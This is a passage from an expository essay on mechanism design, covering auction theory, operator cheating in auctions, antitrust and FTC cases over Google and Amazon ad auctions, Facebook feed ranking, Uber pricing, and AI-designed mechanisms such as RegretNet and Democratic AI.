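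But the bidders can also both report 10 every time. A bidder who values the object at 100 then expects to gain 60, and one who values it at 10 expects to gain 15. Reporting 100 would bring the first bidder nothing and cost the second 90, so neither has a reason to change. The seller gives away the object and 20 in cash in every auction. Both bidders prefer this equilibrium to the intended one, in which they report honestly and gain nothing on average. The seller can't detect it from the reports, because two honest bidders with low values would send the same ones.

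Myerson notes this "unfortunate second equilibrium" and supplies another set of payments under which the honest equilibrium is the only one. The designer has to make such repairs, usually before bidding starts. Theorists have often removed unwanted equilibria by adding a contest to the rules. For instance, when reports conflict, whoever names the largest number gets their favourite outcome. Nobody can settle on a bad result, because someone can always name a larger number. Critics objected that a game with no equilibrium hardly predicts behaviour. *Maskin Meets Abreu and Matsushima* (2021) answers them by showing that a finite mechanism can implement any monotonic goal without such contests if the designer can use lotteries and payments.

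### Goals that no mechanism can reach

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when a seller and a buyer each know only their own value for an item, no mechanism can bring about every worthwhile sale in equilibrium unless it uses outside money or leaves one of them expecting to lose by taking part. The result holds if the two ranges of possible values overlap and every value within each range is possible.

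Vickrey's pricing helps show why. It keeps the buyer honest by charging him the lowest value he could have reported and still got the object, which is the seller's value. It keeps the seller honest by paying her the highest value she could have reported and still made the sale, which is the buyer's value. If she values the object at 0.3 and he values it at 0.7, he pays 0.3 and she receives 0.7, so someone else must supply the other 0.4. If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the shortfall averages 1/6 over all possible pairs, which equals the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no scheme can achieve every worthwhile sale for a smaller subsidy.

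They also worked out the best a designer can do without a subsidy, and what a broker would do if the two traders could deal only through him.

| A sale takes place if the buyer's value is higher by at least | Share of the possible gains realised | Average cost or profit for a third party |
|---|---|---|
| any amount | 100% | costs 1/6 |
| 1/4 | 84% | none |
| 1/2 | 50% | earns 1/24 |

As with the reserve price, one number separates a rule that serves the traders from a rule that serves the broker.

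A simple game reaches the middle row, and no other game would do better on average. Each trader names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite cite, a seller with a value of 0.4 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, although a sale would have been worth 0.2 to them in total.

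A designer who still wants every worthwhile sale can look for somebody to pay the subsidy, or bring in more buyers and sellers, because the losses shrink as a market grows. She can also settle for 84 per cent. The split-the-difference game can't do any of these things. Two neighbours who had never heard of mechanism design might play it because it seemed fair, and it would be just as efficient.

### What pursuit would take

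The auction with a reserve of 1/2 had no way to detect that the bidders' values had doubled. To pursue revenue, a system would need to collect evidence about what bidders will pay, be able to change its own reserve, and keep using revenue as the standard for those changes. In the uniform case, a simple program could do this by estimating *b*, the top of the range, and setting the reserve at half of it. When values doubled, the reserve would rise to 1.

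But the evidence used to set a bidder's price can't come from their bid in the same sale. Suppose Ana values the print at 1.6 and Ben values it at 0.3. Under the fixed reserve, Ana bids honestly and pays 0.5. If the program instead uses her bid as evidence that the range has doubled and immediately raises the reserve to 1, she pays twice as much. She would do better to bid 0.9, which fits the old range and leaves the reserve at 0.5. A seller who wants honest bids therefore has to learn from other bidders or from earlier sales, though bidders who expect to return have a reason to underbid in those earlier sales too.

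Adjusting the rule at the wrong moment can also defeat the goal. If neither Ana nor Ben bids as high as the reserve, the seller would earn more that day by selling the print for whatever she can get. But once bidders expect her to do that, the reserve no longer raises anyone's price. She earns more overall by choosing the rule to raise revenue and keeping to it even when she loses a sale. A mechanism's rigidity can therefore be part of how its owner pursues a goal, so it is a poor reason to think she has none.

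"Set the reserve at half the estimated range" is still a fixed rule, though a longer one, and it will fail if values stop being uniform. If most bidders value the print at about 0.9 and a few collectors would pay 2, a reserve of 1 turns away nearly everyone. A program that tried different reserves and kept the one that earned the most would cope with this change too, because it would compare results instead of relying on a formula. Even a complete implementation handles only the changes that its designer put into the model. The more kinds of change a system can respond to in service of the same end, the more reason there is to say that it pursues that end.

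## Fixed auction rules and marketplaces that are constantly retuned

An auction with a fixed reserve price keeps that price even if the bidders' values double, because its rules have no way to adjust it. In most commercial marketplaces, a person or program detects such changes and can adjust the rules. A government can rarely change the published rules of a spectrum auction before the next sale, but an operator who calculates the results privately can bend a rule during the sale. An internet company can test a new pricing formula on a small share of users and extend it to everyone a few weeks later. A learning system may set a new price for every search.

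### Breaking a published rule

Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that the operator will follow it. Suppose a seller announces a sealed second-price auction for a painting. Ana bids $10,000 and should pay the second-highest bid, Ben's $7,000, but only the seller sees both bids. If the seller claims that the runner-up bid $9,900, Ana pays $2,900 too much and never finds out.

*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2017) analyses this temptation. In its model, the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately and may break the rules whenever no single bidder could detect it. An auction is credible if the auctioneer still does best by following the rules. The paper's result covers auctions that maximise the seller's revenue and charge only the winner, assuming that bidders' values are independent and come from the same range. No such auction can be both sealed-bid and credible while also making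 honest bidding every bidder's best strategy.

| Format | One round of sealed bids | Honest bidding is always best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open, with rising bids | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction Ana pays her own bid, so the auctioneer gains nothing by inventing a rival. The open auction is credible because inventing a rival there could lose him the sale. Suppose values are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the reserve is 1/2, and Ben drops out at 0.6, leaving only Ana. The auctioneer could pretend that someone else is still bidding and push the price to 0.7. But he knows only that Ana's value is above 0.6, so there is a one in four chance that she drops out and he loses the sale. He would earn 0.525 on average, less than the 0.6 he could have had for certain. In the sealed second-price auction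 he has already seen Ana's bid, so he can push the price right up to it without risk.

The argument depends on the reserve price. Without one, if Ben dropped out at 0.2, an auctioneer who pretended Ben was still bidding until the price reached 0.5 would earn 0.31 on average, more than the 0.2 from an honest sale.

Acquisition Talk's *An auction trilemma?* (2019) points out that some internet advertising auctions have to finish in milliseconds, which rules out formats with several rounds. An advertising platform that wants the most revenue therefore has to choose between a sealed second-price auction, where advertisers can bid honestly but have to trust the platform, and a first-price auction, where they don't have to trust it but have to guess what their rivals will bid.

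Even the first-price auction stops being credible when bidders don't know what the item is worth to the seller, according to *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025). The seller can approach the bidders one at a time. If all but the last bid too little, she would rather lower the reserve slightly for the last bidder than risk keeping the item, and he will assume that this was the reserve all along.

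Cryptography can partly solve this problem. In one scheme, bidders publish encrypted bids and reveal them later, so the auctioneer can't invent a bid after seeing the real ones. Early versions relied on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) reports that later versions need only a channel where everyone can see every post, though the guarantees still depend on how the bidders' values are distributed.

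Hurwicz took the title of his Nobel lecture, "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?", from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put guards on an unfaithful wife because the guards were no more trustworthy. Hurwicz notes that Plato, about five centuries earlier, had thought it absurd that a city's guardians should need oversight. A credible auction requires neither trust in the auctioneer's character nor outside oversight, because following the rules is in his own interest. The sealed second-price auction does need oversight, and for years it was the model for selling advertisements online.

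### How a search engine sells its ads

When someone searches for running shoes, the search engine finds the advertisers that have bid on those words, each naming the most it will pay for a click. The search engine estimates the quality of each ad, largely from the chance that this person will click on it, and multiplies the bid by the quality to get a score. Ads below the reserve drop out, and the others appear in order of score. When somebody clicks on an ad, the advertiser pays just enough to stay ahead of the next ad. Economists call this the generalised second-price auction.

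Suppose three shops compete for two places.

| Shop | Highest price it will pay per click | Expected clicks per 100 views | Score | Price it pays per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | 10 | 20 | 15 ÷ 10 = $1.50 |
| B | $3 | 5 | 15 | 6 ÷ 5 = $1.20 |
| C | $1 | 6 | 6 | no place |

Shop A gets the top place even though Shop B bid more, because people are twice as likely to click on A's ad. Honest bidding isn't always best in this format, since a shop may prefer a lower place with cheaper clicks.

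The search engine can raise its revenue without changing the published description. If it sets a reserve of $1.40 a click, shop C drops out and B pays $1.40. If it instead raises its estimate of B's quality from 5 to 6, B's score becomes 18 and A pays $1.80. B then pays $1, but A gets twice as many clicks, so the search engine earns more overall. The ads stay in the same order, and shop A can't tell whether its price rose because of a rival's bid or a change in the formula.

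### What the courts found about Google

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that accompany the results. Most of the case concerned the contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers, but Mehta also examined Google's ad auctions.

He found that Google had used the formula to raise prices. One adjustment, called squashing, narrowed the gap between the quality estimates of the winner and the runner-up, so that the winner, like shop A, paid more. Another sometimes swapped the top two ads at random when their scores were close, which gave advertisers a reason to bid more for a safe lead. Google ran experiments to learn how advertisers would respond. It did not consider its rivals' prices, and it raised its own in steps small enough for advertisers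 to mistake them for the ordinary fluctuations of an auction. Google replied that its ads had improved and were worth more.

The target here was revenue from text ads, the measurement came from the experiments, and the correction was a new formula. Google's staff were looking for the highest price advertisers would accept, so they would presumably have withdrawn the change if advertisers had responded by spending much less.

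In September 2025 Mehta let Google keep its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some data and search results with rivals. He also required it to disclose material changes to its ad auctions publicly, to stop it from fine-tuning them to raise prices. Google has appealed against both the ruling and the remedies, and the appeals court will hear the case in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). The government has also appealed, and wants to stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In October 2026 Mehta voiced concern about delays in the remedies (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*).

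A second case concerns the ads on other companies' websites. A publisher, such as a newspaper, uses a program called an ad server to pick an ad for each space, and the server can request bids from exchanges, which collect them from advertisers. Google owns a leading ad server, DFP, and a leading exchange, AdX. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in Virginia found that Google had illegally monopolised both markets and tied the two products together.

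Here the operator, Google, also had an interest in who won. Under a rule called First Look, its exchange, AdX, could buy a space before rival exchanges could bid. Under Last Look, AdX could see the best rival offer before making its own. If a rival offered $5, AdX could win the space for $5.01, even if the rival would have gone to $6. Unified Pricing Rules stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, counts all three among the policies that fortified Google's monopoly. Google could have announced all three in full, so an auction can serve its operator even when the operator never breaks a rule.

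The government wanted Google to sell AdX, arguing that nobody could trust the company to run it fairly. Brinkema refused. National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case* quotes her as writing that "lack of trust alone" could not justify a forced sale. Instead, she banned the three rules for most auctions of this kind and appointed a monitor who will have access to Google's documents, employees and source code for six years.

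She also required Google to give publishers a data file for each ad so that they can check the auction themselves. According to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*, the file will show the candidate prices, any adjustments to them and the reason the winner won. Akbarpour and Li's auctioneer can cheat only in ways nobody can detect, so such files would leave him less room to do so, provided that publishers read them and Google compiles them honestly. The plaintiffs' expert estimated that ending Unified Pricing Rules alone would cut AdX's fee from 20 per cent of each sale to about 16.6 per cent.

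Google and the Justice Department filed drafts of the final order in October 2026. They agree on the core remedies but not on who should nominate the monitor. AdExchanger's *Google And The DOJ Filed Their Proposed Final Judgments* reports that the government wants to draw up a list for Google to choose from, while Google wants to draw up the list itself. The order takes effect 60 days after the judge signs it. Google plans to appeal, and *Google Will Seek To Pause Ad Tech Case For DOJ Appeal* (Perlman, 2026) reports that it will also ask a New York court to postpone a related private trial in the meantime.

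### A feed with a points system

Google's staff changed a formula and watched the results, and Facebook's staff have tuned its news feed in much the same way. The feed has no prices, but people and publishers compete for places in it under rules the company writes.

The target of Facebook's ranking program is unusually well documented. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal he gave his product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. Internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, later gave to the press show how the company scored these interactions. A like was worth one point, a reshare five and a substantial comment thirty, with adjustments for how close the two people were. The program predicted how many points each post would earn and put the posts with the highest predictions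 near the top.

Some results were not what the company had said it wanted. Its researchers warned that the system rewarded outrage, and found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation. According to a colleague's note from April 2020, Zuckerberg would not adopt one proposed remedy across the board if it materially reduced interactions. Later that year the company cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. People then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active on the site as before. Facebook has denied that its ranking changes were the source of wider social divisions.

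In the autumn of 2020, academics working with the company tested the ranking more directly by giving some consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on Facebook. They saw less uncivil language but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes hardly changed over three months. The ranking clearly held people's attention, which made it valuable to the company, but the evidence that it made their interactions more meaningful is much weaker.

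### Uber's prices in Britain

Uber's prices change faster than a points system does, because the company's software sets the fare and the driver's pay for each trip. Uber has long said that higher fares at busy times bring out more drivers and shorten waits, but it has not published the full objective behind its current pricing, so outsiders can't easily tell what the prices are meant to achieve.

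Researchers at the University of Oxford, working with drivers and trade unionists, studied the results without relying on Uber. They collected the records of 258 British drivers, covering 1.5 million trips, and compared the periods before and after Uber introduced a new form of dynamic pricing in 2023. Previously, Uber took a fixed commission, so a driver's pay followed the fare fairly closely. Under the new system, the fare could change without a matching change in pay.

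Uber's median share of the fare rose from about 25 to 29 per cent, and on some trips it exceeded half. Drivers' average hourly earnings, adjusted for inflation but before their own costs, fell from roughly £22 to £19. They also spent more time waiting for work, their pay became harder to predict, and the differences between drivers grew. Uber disputed the figures.

The study has no comparison group, and the drivers volunteered their data, so some of the fall in pay may have other causes, such as an increase in the number of drivers. The change in Uber's share is harder to explain that way, because the company's software sets how each fare is divided. Uber would have an obvious reason to keep more of the money if the software's target included profit, but not if the target were only short waits. It might also have raised its share to pay for lower fares elsewhere, and only its own records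 could show which explanation is right.

### Amazon's invented bidder

Amazon sells ad slots beside the search results in its shop, and since 2019 it has used a system that resets the minimum price for each slot in real time. On 31 August 2026, 22 states and the FTC, the US agency that polices unfair trade and competition, sued the company. The suit accuses Amazon of deceiving its advertisers and is not an antitrust case, as PPC Land's *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon* explains. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

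For years, Amazon told advertisers that a winner would pay one cent more than the next highest bid. The FTC alleges that Amazon then secretly added what Amazon's staff called a "soft reserve price". Amazon confirms that it uses soft reserves and calls them an estimate of the true market value of each ad slot. A winner pays the soft reserve or its own bid, whichever is lower.

Suppose a shop bids $2 and needs only $1.20 to stay ahead of its nearest rival. With a soft reserve of $1.60 it pays $1.60, and with a soft reserve of $2.50 it pays its full $2 bid. An ordinary reserve of $2.50 would have lost Amazon the sale, and that risk usually stops sellers from setting reserves too high. A soft reserve loses no sales at first, so the only limit is that advertisers may later notice and lower their bids.

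The FTC alleges that Amazon worked hard to keep advertisers from noticing. It says the share of winners who paid their full bid rose from 30–40 per cent in 2021 to about 80 per cent in 2024, and that Amazon staff wrote of an "invented auction participant" and a second price that they calculated themselves. If so, Amazon was doing on a huge scale what the seller does to Ana by inventing a bid of $9,900. CBS News' *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon over alleged secret ad surcharge scheme* reports that North Carolina's attorney general says Amazon tested how far it could raise the charges undetected.

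Amazon denies deceiving anyone. It says that it has told advertisers since 2018 that they may pay up to their full bid, that reserve prices are common in the industry, and that the outdated descriptions were in little-used training materials. It argues that advertisers base their bids on results, not on descriptions of the auction. It also says that the average cost of a click, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024 while the average winning bid fell by half, because its system increasingly favoured relevant ads over high bids.

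These figures are consistent with the FTC's. If winning bids halved and the cost of a click did not fall, winners were paying roughly twice as large a share of their bids in 2024 as in 2019, as one would expect when a second-price auction turns into a first-price one. The figures are also consistent with Amazon's claim that advertisers are better off, because a relevant ad may be worth more per click. Neither side's numbers show what prices would have been without the soft reserve.

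Amazon and the FTC also disagree about what the reserve is meant to achieve. Amazon says its system estimates what a place is worth and adjusts the reserve when the estimate changes. The FTC says executives unhappy with advertising revenue raised the reserve to meet revenue targets, especially before busy shopping days. Higher reserves on those days fit both accounts, since places are worth more when more people are shopping. Better evidence would come from a quarter in which revenue fell behind plan while shoppers behaved as usual. If reserves rose in that quarter, it would suggest that Amazon was raising them to meet revenue targets.

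### An auction that a neural network learned

In Amazon's auction, people chose the form of the pricing rule and software supplies the numbers. Engineers at the Chinese company Alibaba went further with Deep Neural Auctions, a system they described in 2021 and had already used to sell ads on the company's shopping site Taobao.

The network scores all the ads competing for a page together, using their bids, predicted clicks and other details. Its designers constrained it so that a higher bid always raises an ad's score. The ads with the highest scores win, and each winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept its place. This preserves the logic of next-price payment while the network learns how much weight to give everything other than the bid.

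The network was hard to train. Networks learn by making small changes to their settings and following those that improve the result, but most small changes leave the ranking of ads the same until two ads abruptly swap places. During training, the engineers replaced the sorting step with a smooth approximation, so that the network could also learn from changes that only brought two ads closer to swapping.

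The system's target is a weighted mix of measures such as revenue, clicks and sales, measured on a large record of past auctions. The engineers reported that in live tests on Taobao, the system did significantly better than other formats in wide commercial use. The company ran these tests itself and chose the measures on which the system scored higher.

If buyers' habits changed, further training on new auctions would change how the network scores ads without anybody writing a new rule. But somebody would have to change the weights if the company decided that it was favouring revenue too much over shoppers' experience.

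### Firm, loop or one system

Each of these tuned marketplaces has the parts that cybernetics looks for in a system with a goal.

| Marketplace | Target | Measurement | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's search ads | Revenue from text ads | Experiments on how advertisers respond | Staff change the formula |
| Facebook's feed | Points for interactions | Likes, comments and shares | Software reorders posts, and staff change the points |
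| Uber's British trips | Not public | Trips, fares and pay | Software sets new prices for each trip |
| Amazon's search ads | Value of each place, or revenue (disputed) | Bids and sales | Software resets the reserve |
| Taobao's ads | Weighted mix of revenue, clicks and sales | Records of past auctions | Training changes the scores |

The software in a constantly retuned marketplace usually adjusts when the quantity it measures falls, which a fixed auction can't do. But if that quantity holds up and no longer reflects what people wanted, the software keeps optimizing for it. Facebook's ranking kept rewarding comments after the company's researchers had concluded that many of them were angry. People had to intervene, and they took a long time to do it.

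Firms change their methods while keeping their goals, which also favours the view that the firm is the agent and the marketplace its instrument. In 2019, Google stopped using Last Look and introduced Unified Pricing Rules. In its search auctions, it used squashing and then random swaps. Any one of these rules would fail the adaptation test because it stays the same when its effects change, but Google passes because it replaced rules that no longer suited it.

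A defender of the loop can point out that the software in these marketplaces does much of the adapting itself. Unlike the maker of Pettit's look-up table, the engineers at Alibaba did not work out the score for each possible set of ads. Amazon says that its reserves are not predictable by anyone, "including Amazon or the advertiser". The defender can add that it matters little that staff can replace the target. A sales team still pursues sales of vans after its manager switches it from selling cars, and Pettit's robot didn't choose its own goal either.

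This argument makes a good case that a tuning loop has a goal, at least in the modest sense in which the robot has one, but a poor case that the loop owns that goal. When Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, the ranking program began to optimize the new total and did nothing to bring back the old one. Of the four marks of ownership, the program had only the power to restore the target. The company set the target, changed it and answered for it.

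The remaining view is that market and firm form one system. Executives learn what their marketplace is doing mostly from its measurements, and staff whose bonuses depend on a number will defend it. The company's aims may therefore drift towards whatever its software can measure. When Zuckerberg declined a remedy because it would reduce interactions, he was judging the points system partly by its own points. It is hard to say whether he was only using the points as a measure or had begun to treat raising them as the goal.

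But the system in this view doesn't include everyone in the market. According to the FTC, Amazon's staff feared a "downward spiral" of lower bids if advertisers learned about the surcharges. Advertisers who would work against a system's aim if they understood it are probably not part of the agent pursuing that aim. Uber's drivers are in a similar position. If there is a single system here, it consists of the firm and its software, and it acts on the participants.

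Knowing who can change the target, and what happens when they do, would help to separate these views. If a chief executive replaces the measure and the software, staff and results all follow within a few weeks, the marketplace is an instrument. If the results drift back towards the old measure because managers still reward it and the software has learned from years of data that reflect it, the firm and its software are better described as one system. And if the people in charge could no longer tell what their software was optimizing for, even with full access to it, there would be a stronger case that the loop has a goal of its own. Facebook's experience fits the first description best, though its slowness to act on angry reactions hints at the second.

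Outsiders can also change some of this. Judges Mehta and Brinkema have restricted how Google may pursue revenue from its auctions, but neither has ordered it to pursue something else, so Google's staff will still choose what to maximise within the new rules. The courts have also made clear that the company is responsible for the results. When the FTC sued Amazon over prices that a program calculates, Amazon's reply defended its own choices and the descriptions its staff gave, and did not try to blame the program.

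## When an AI system designs the mechanism

Alibaba's engineers let a network learn how to score ads but chose the rest of the auction's rules themselves. In automated mechanism design, a computer does more of the work. People state an objective and some constraints, and the computer searches for the rules.

### The rule as the unknown

Economists had mostly looked for general mechanisms, such as VCG, that work wherever certain assumptions hold. In *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm proposed treating each setting as a separate optimisation problem. The input is the participants, the preferences each might have, the likelihood of each preference, and an objective such as total welfare. The output is the mechanism that scores highest on the objective among those in which nobody gains by lying. Unlike VCG, this approach doesn't need payments. It can also get around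 some impossibility theorems, because a rule may work for the preferences people actually have even when no rule works for all preferences.

Suppose a clinic can offer a patient a long appointment, a short one or none. Half its patients are urgent cases and half are routine, and only the patient knows which. A long appointment costs the clinic 6 in staff time and a short one costs 1. The clinic wants to maximize its patients' total benefit minus its own costs.

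| | Benefit of a long appointment | Benefit of a short one | Long, minus cost | Short, minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patient | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Routine patient | 3 | 2 | −3 | 1 |

Ideally, urgent patients would get long appointments and routine patients short ones, for an average gain of 2.5. But routine patients also prefer long appointments, so they would claim to be urgent. If each report has to lead to a definite appointment length, the clinic can do no better than treat everyone alike, for an average gain of 0.5.

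A computer allowed to use lotteries finds a better rule. Patients who report a routine problem get a short appointment, and patients who report an urgent one get a long appointment with probability 2/3 and no appointment otherwise. A patient with a routine problem now expects a benefit of 2 whichever they report, so they have no reason to lie. The average gain rises to 1.83.

Few clinics would adopt a rule that sends away one urgent patient in three, but the program's instructions did not rule it out. If the clinic requires that everyone get some appointment, the best possible average falls back to 0.5. The difference between what the clinic wrote and what it meant is easy to see here because there are only two kinds of patient.

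Lotteries also make the search easier. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best rule without them is NP-complete, even with two participants and total welfare as the objective, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. With lotteries, the search becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But people would refuse lotteries in many real applications, according to *Open problem* (2026).

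### RegretNet

Even a linear program becomes too large to solve when participants have many possible preferences. If three bidders can each have any of ten values for each of three items, there are a billion combinations of reports, and the program has to specify an outcome for each. *Automated Mechanism Design*, a 2025 survey by Curry, Fan and colleagues, describes how researchers turned to learning from samples of bidders, and then to neural networks.

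The best known of these networks is RegretNet, which Paul Dütting and colleagues introduced in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017). In 1981 Myerson found the best auction for selling one item, but theorists still know very little about the best auction for several items and several bidders. RegretNet approximates it with two smaller networks. One takes all the bids and calculates each bidder's chance of getting each item, and its last step keeps the chances for any item from adding up to more than one. The other calculates each bidder's payment as a fraction of what her winnings are worth according to her bids. The fraction can't exceed one, so an honest bidder never pays more than her winnings are worth to her.

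Nothing in the design of the networks makes honesty the best strategy, so the training has to encourage it. A bidder's regret is the most she could have gained by lying, given the other bids. Suppose Ana values a print at 0.8 and Ben bids 0.3. In a first-price auction, an honest bid earns Ana nothing and a bid just above 0.3 earns her almost 0.5, so her regret is almost 0.5. In a second-price auction it is zero. Training looks for the network settings that minimise

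−*revenue* + Σ *λᵢrᵢ* + (*ρ*/2) Σ *rᵢ*²

where *rᵢ* is bidder *i*'s average regret, and *λᵢ* and *ρ* determine how heavily regret counts. The program repeatedly holds the networks still while it searches for each sampled bidder's most profitable lie. It then adjusts the networks to raise revenue and make those lies less profitable.

In nearly every setting where theorists knew the best auction, RegretNet came close to its revenue and used similar rules for who gets what. It also produced auctions for settings that nobody had solved. In some cases it earned slightly more than the best auction in which bidders can't gain by lying. This is a warning sign, because it is possible only if RegretNet's bidders can still gain a little by lying.

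Curry and colleagues note that even a small reward for lying may change bids a good deal. A search over samples can also miss large rewards that only a few rare bidders could get. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) later addressed both problems by formally verifying that honesty was the best strategy in every RegretNet auction used for comparison. These auctions were small, however, and the researchers thought that auctions with three or more bidders might need far more training.

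Another solution is to have the network write a menu of prices for each bidder. If an auction offers Ana the lamp for 5, the rug for 4 or both for 7, and the prices don't depend on her bid, she can't do better than report her values honestly and let the program pick her favourite option. But the program may pick the lamp for both Ana and Ben. GemNet, which Curry and colleagues call the state of the art, trains the network to make such clashes rare, and a second program then adjusts the prices until none can occur.

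As of March 2025, Curry and colleagues knew of no important market that used the most general of these methods. Narrower methods were already valuable. Yahoo, for example, had added millions of dollars in revenue by optimising a single parameter of its ad auctions.

### When people write the objective

Dütting and colleagues chose revenue as RegretNet's objective, as Myerson had for his auction. The training process then searched for rules that would achieve it. The trained network is fixed, so it fails the adaptation test, but the training process passes because richer bidders in the sample would have produced a different auction.

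Like Facebook's ranking program, though, the training process does not restore an objective that its engineers replace. The people who write and can rewrite the training objective therefore have a strong claim to own it.

Engineers who train an AI system to design a mechanism may own more of its objective than they realise. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) distinguishes constraints that engineers build into a network, such as never selling an item twice, from constraints such as honesty, whose violations they only penalise. Training can loosen a penalised constraint to raise revenue. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) lists the starting values of *λ* and *ρ* among the settings that control this trade-off. An engineer who adjusts them to make training run smoothly is also deciding how much bidders can gain by lying, much as officials set part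 of the spectrum auctions' objective when they chose how far to favour small firms.

Bidders in RegretNet's model have fixed values and can only lie about them, whereas taxpayers can change how much they earn. The AI Economist (2022), by Stephan Zheng and colleagues, accounts for this by training on two levels. Simulated people learn how to act under the current taxes, while a planner learns which taxes to set given how people respond. Suppose a worker would earn $100 a day untaxed but cuts her hours as the tax rate *t* rises, so that she earns 100(1 − *t*). A planner scored only on revenue would tax her at 100 per cent and collect nothing if it assumed she would always earn $100. If it had seen her adjust, it would choose 50 per cent and collect $25.

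Researchers still decide what counts as a good result, but they also create the simulated people on whom the mechanism is tested. A tax schedule that works on simulated workers will work on real ones only if real workers respond the same way. In *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also object that the AI Economist's policies are neural networks, which an official can't check line by line.

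### When voters supply the objective

The designer can ask people which rules they prefer and train a system to satisfy those preferences, instead of choosing an objective such as revenue. Freedman and colleagues did something similar when they derived weights for kidney patients from public judgements. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, applied the idea to a whole mechanism in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022).

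Koster and colleagues used a game with four players and ten rounds. In each round one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same number, between 2 and 10 depending on the group. Players choose how many coins to put in a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent, and the mechanism divides the fund among them. The researchers compared three familiar rules for dividing the fund. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone the same amount. The libertarian rule pays players in proportion to the number of coins they put in, and the liberal egalitarian rule pays them in proportion to the share of their own coins they put in.

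Suppose the players have 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins. The rich player contributes half of hers and the others contribute everything. This makes a fund of 11 coins, which grows to 17.6.

| Rule | Rich player gets back | Each poor player gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions declined under the strict egalitarian rule as players left it to others to contribute. Contributions rose under the libertarian rule, but that rule preserves inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poorer players soon gave more, but the richest did not.

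The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then trained a second system to design a rule that would win as many of these virtual players' votes as possible. They tested the rule on new people, added the new data and repeated the process. In the final tests, groups played under two rules and voted on which to use in another round for money.

| Rival to the learned rule | Votes cast | Share for the learned rule |
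|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 55% |
| Rule trained on purely self-interested virtual players | 736 | 57% |
| Human referees | 244 | 63% |

The learned rule is close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was modest, and in the most unequal groups it won only 47 per cent of the vote, too close to half to show a preference either way. The human referees had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. Beating referees with so little training does not show that the system was better than experts.

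Under majority voting, three poor players could vote to take everything from the rich one. The system trained on self-interested virtual players did roughly this, paying out mainly to the poorer three. The rich player soon stopped contributing, everyone ended up with less, and real voters preferred the other rule. This result is reassuring for the game, where the rich player can keep her coins, but less so for minorities who have nothing to withhold.

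Koster and colleagues wanted to avoid building in AI researchers' own values. They partly succeeded, since no researcher decided that free riders should get almost nothing. But researchers did decide that a majority vote would settle the question, that the voters would be online players in groups of four, and that players would vote for the game they would rather play again for money. Their votes therefore reflect both what they think is fair and what pays them.

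Once training ends, the learned rule only converts contributions into payouts, so it wouldn't change even if later players hated it. Their reactions would affect the rule only if the researchers repeated the cycle of modelling, training and testing. So the voters supplied much of the content of the objective without owning it, like customers answering a survey. They would own more of it if they could call a new vote, reject every rule on offer or change how votes count.

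### Rules written as code

Language models can write mechanisms as short programs that people can read. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes this as an alternative to older methods, which might produce "a giant inscrutable table of numbers", and to neural networks, which are no easier to read. Wang and colleagues tried it on a simulated hospital, where the constraints matter as much as the objective.

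In the simulator, an administrator sets the hospital's rules, including how strongly staff pay depends on profit and on quality, how many patients the wards can take, and how large the bonuses are. Medical teams may respond by turning away or delaying patients, or by changing how much effort they put into treating them. The hospital's coders, who record each patient's condition for billing, may overstate how serious it is (up-coding).

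Simple fixes often reduced one problem but worsened another. When Wang and colleagues raised the chance of an audit, up-coding under balanced incentives fell from 64 per cent to almost none, but the teams' preference for easy patients more than doubled. Larger bonuses for measured performance made the measure a worse guide to patients' true health. The correlation between the two was already −0.45 without bonuses, and it fell to −0.84 with the largest.

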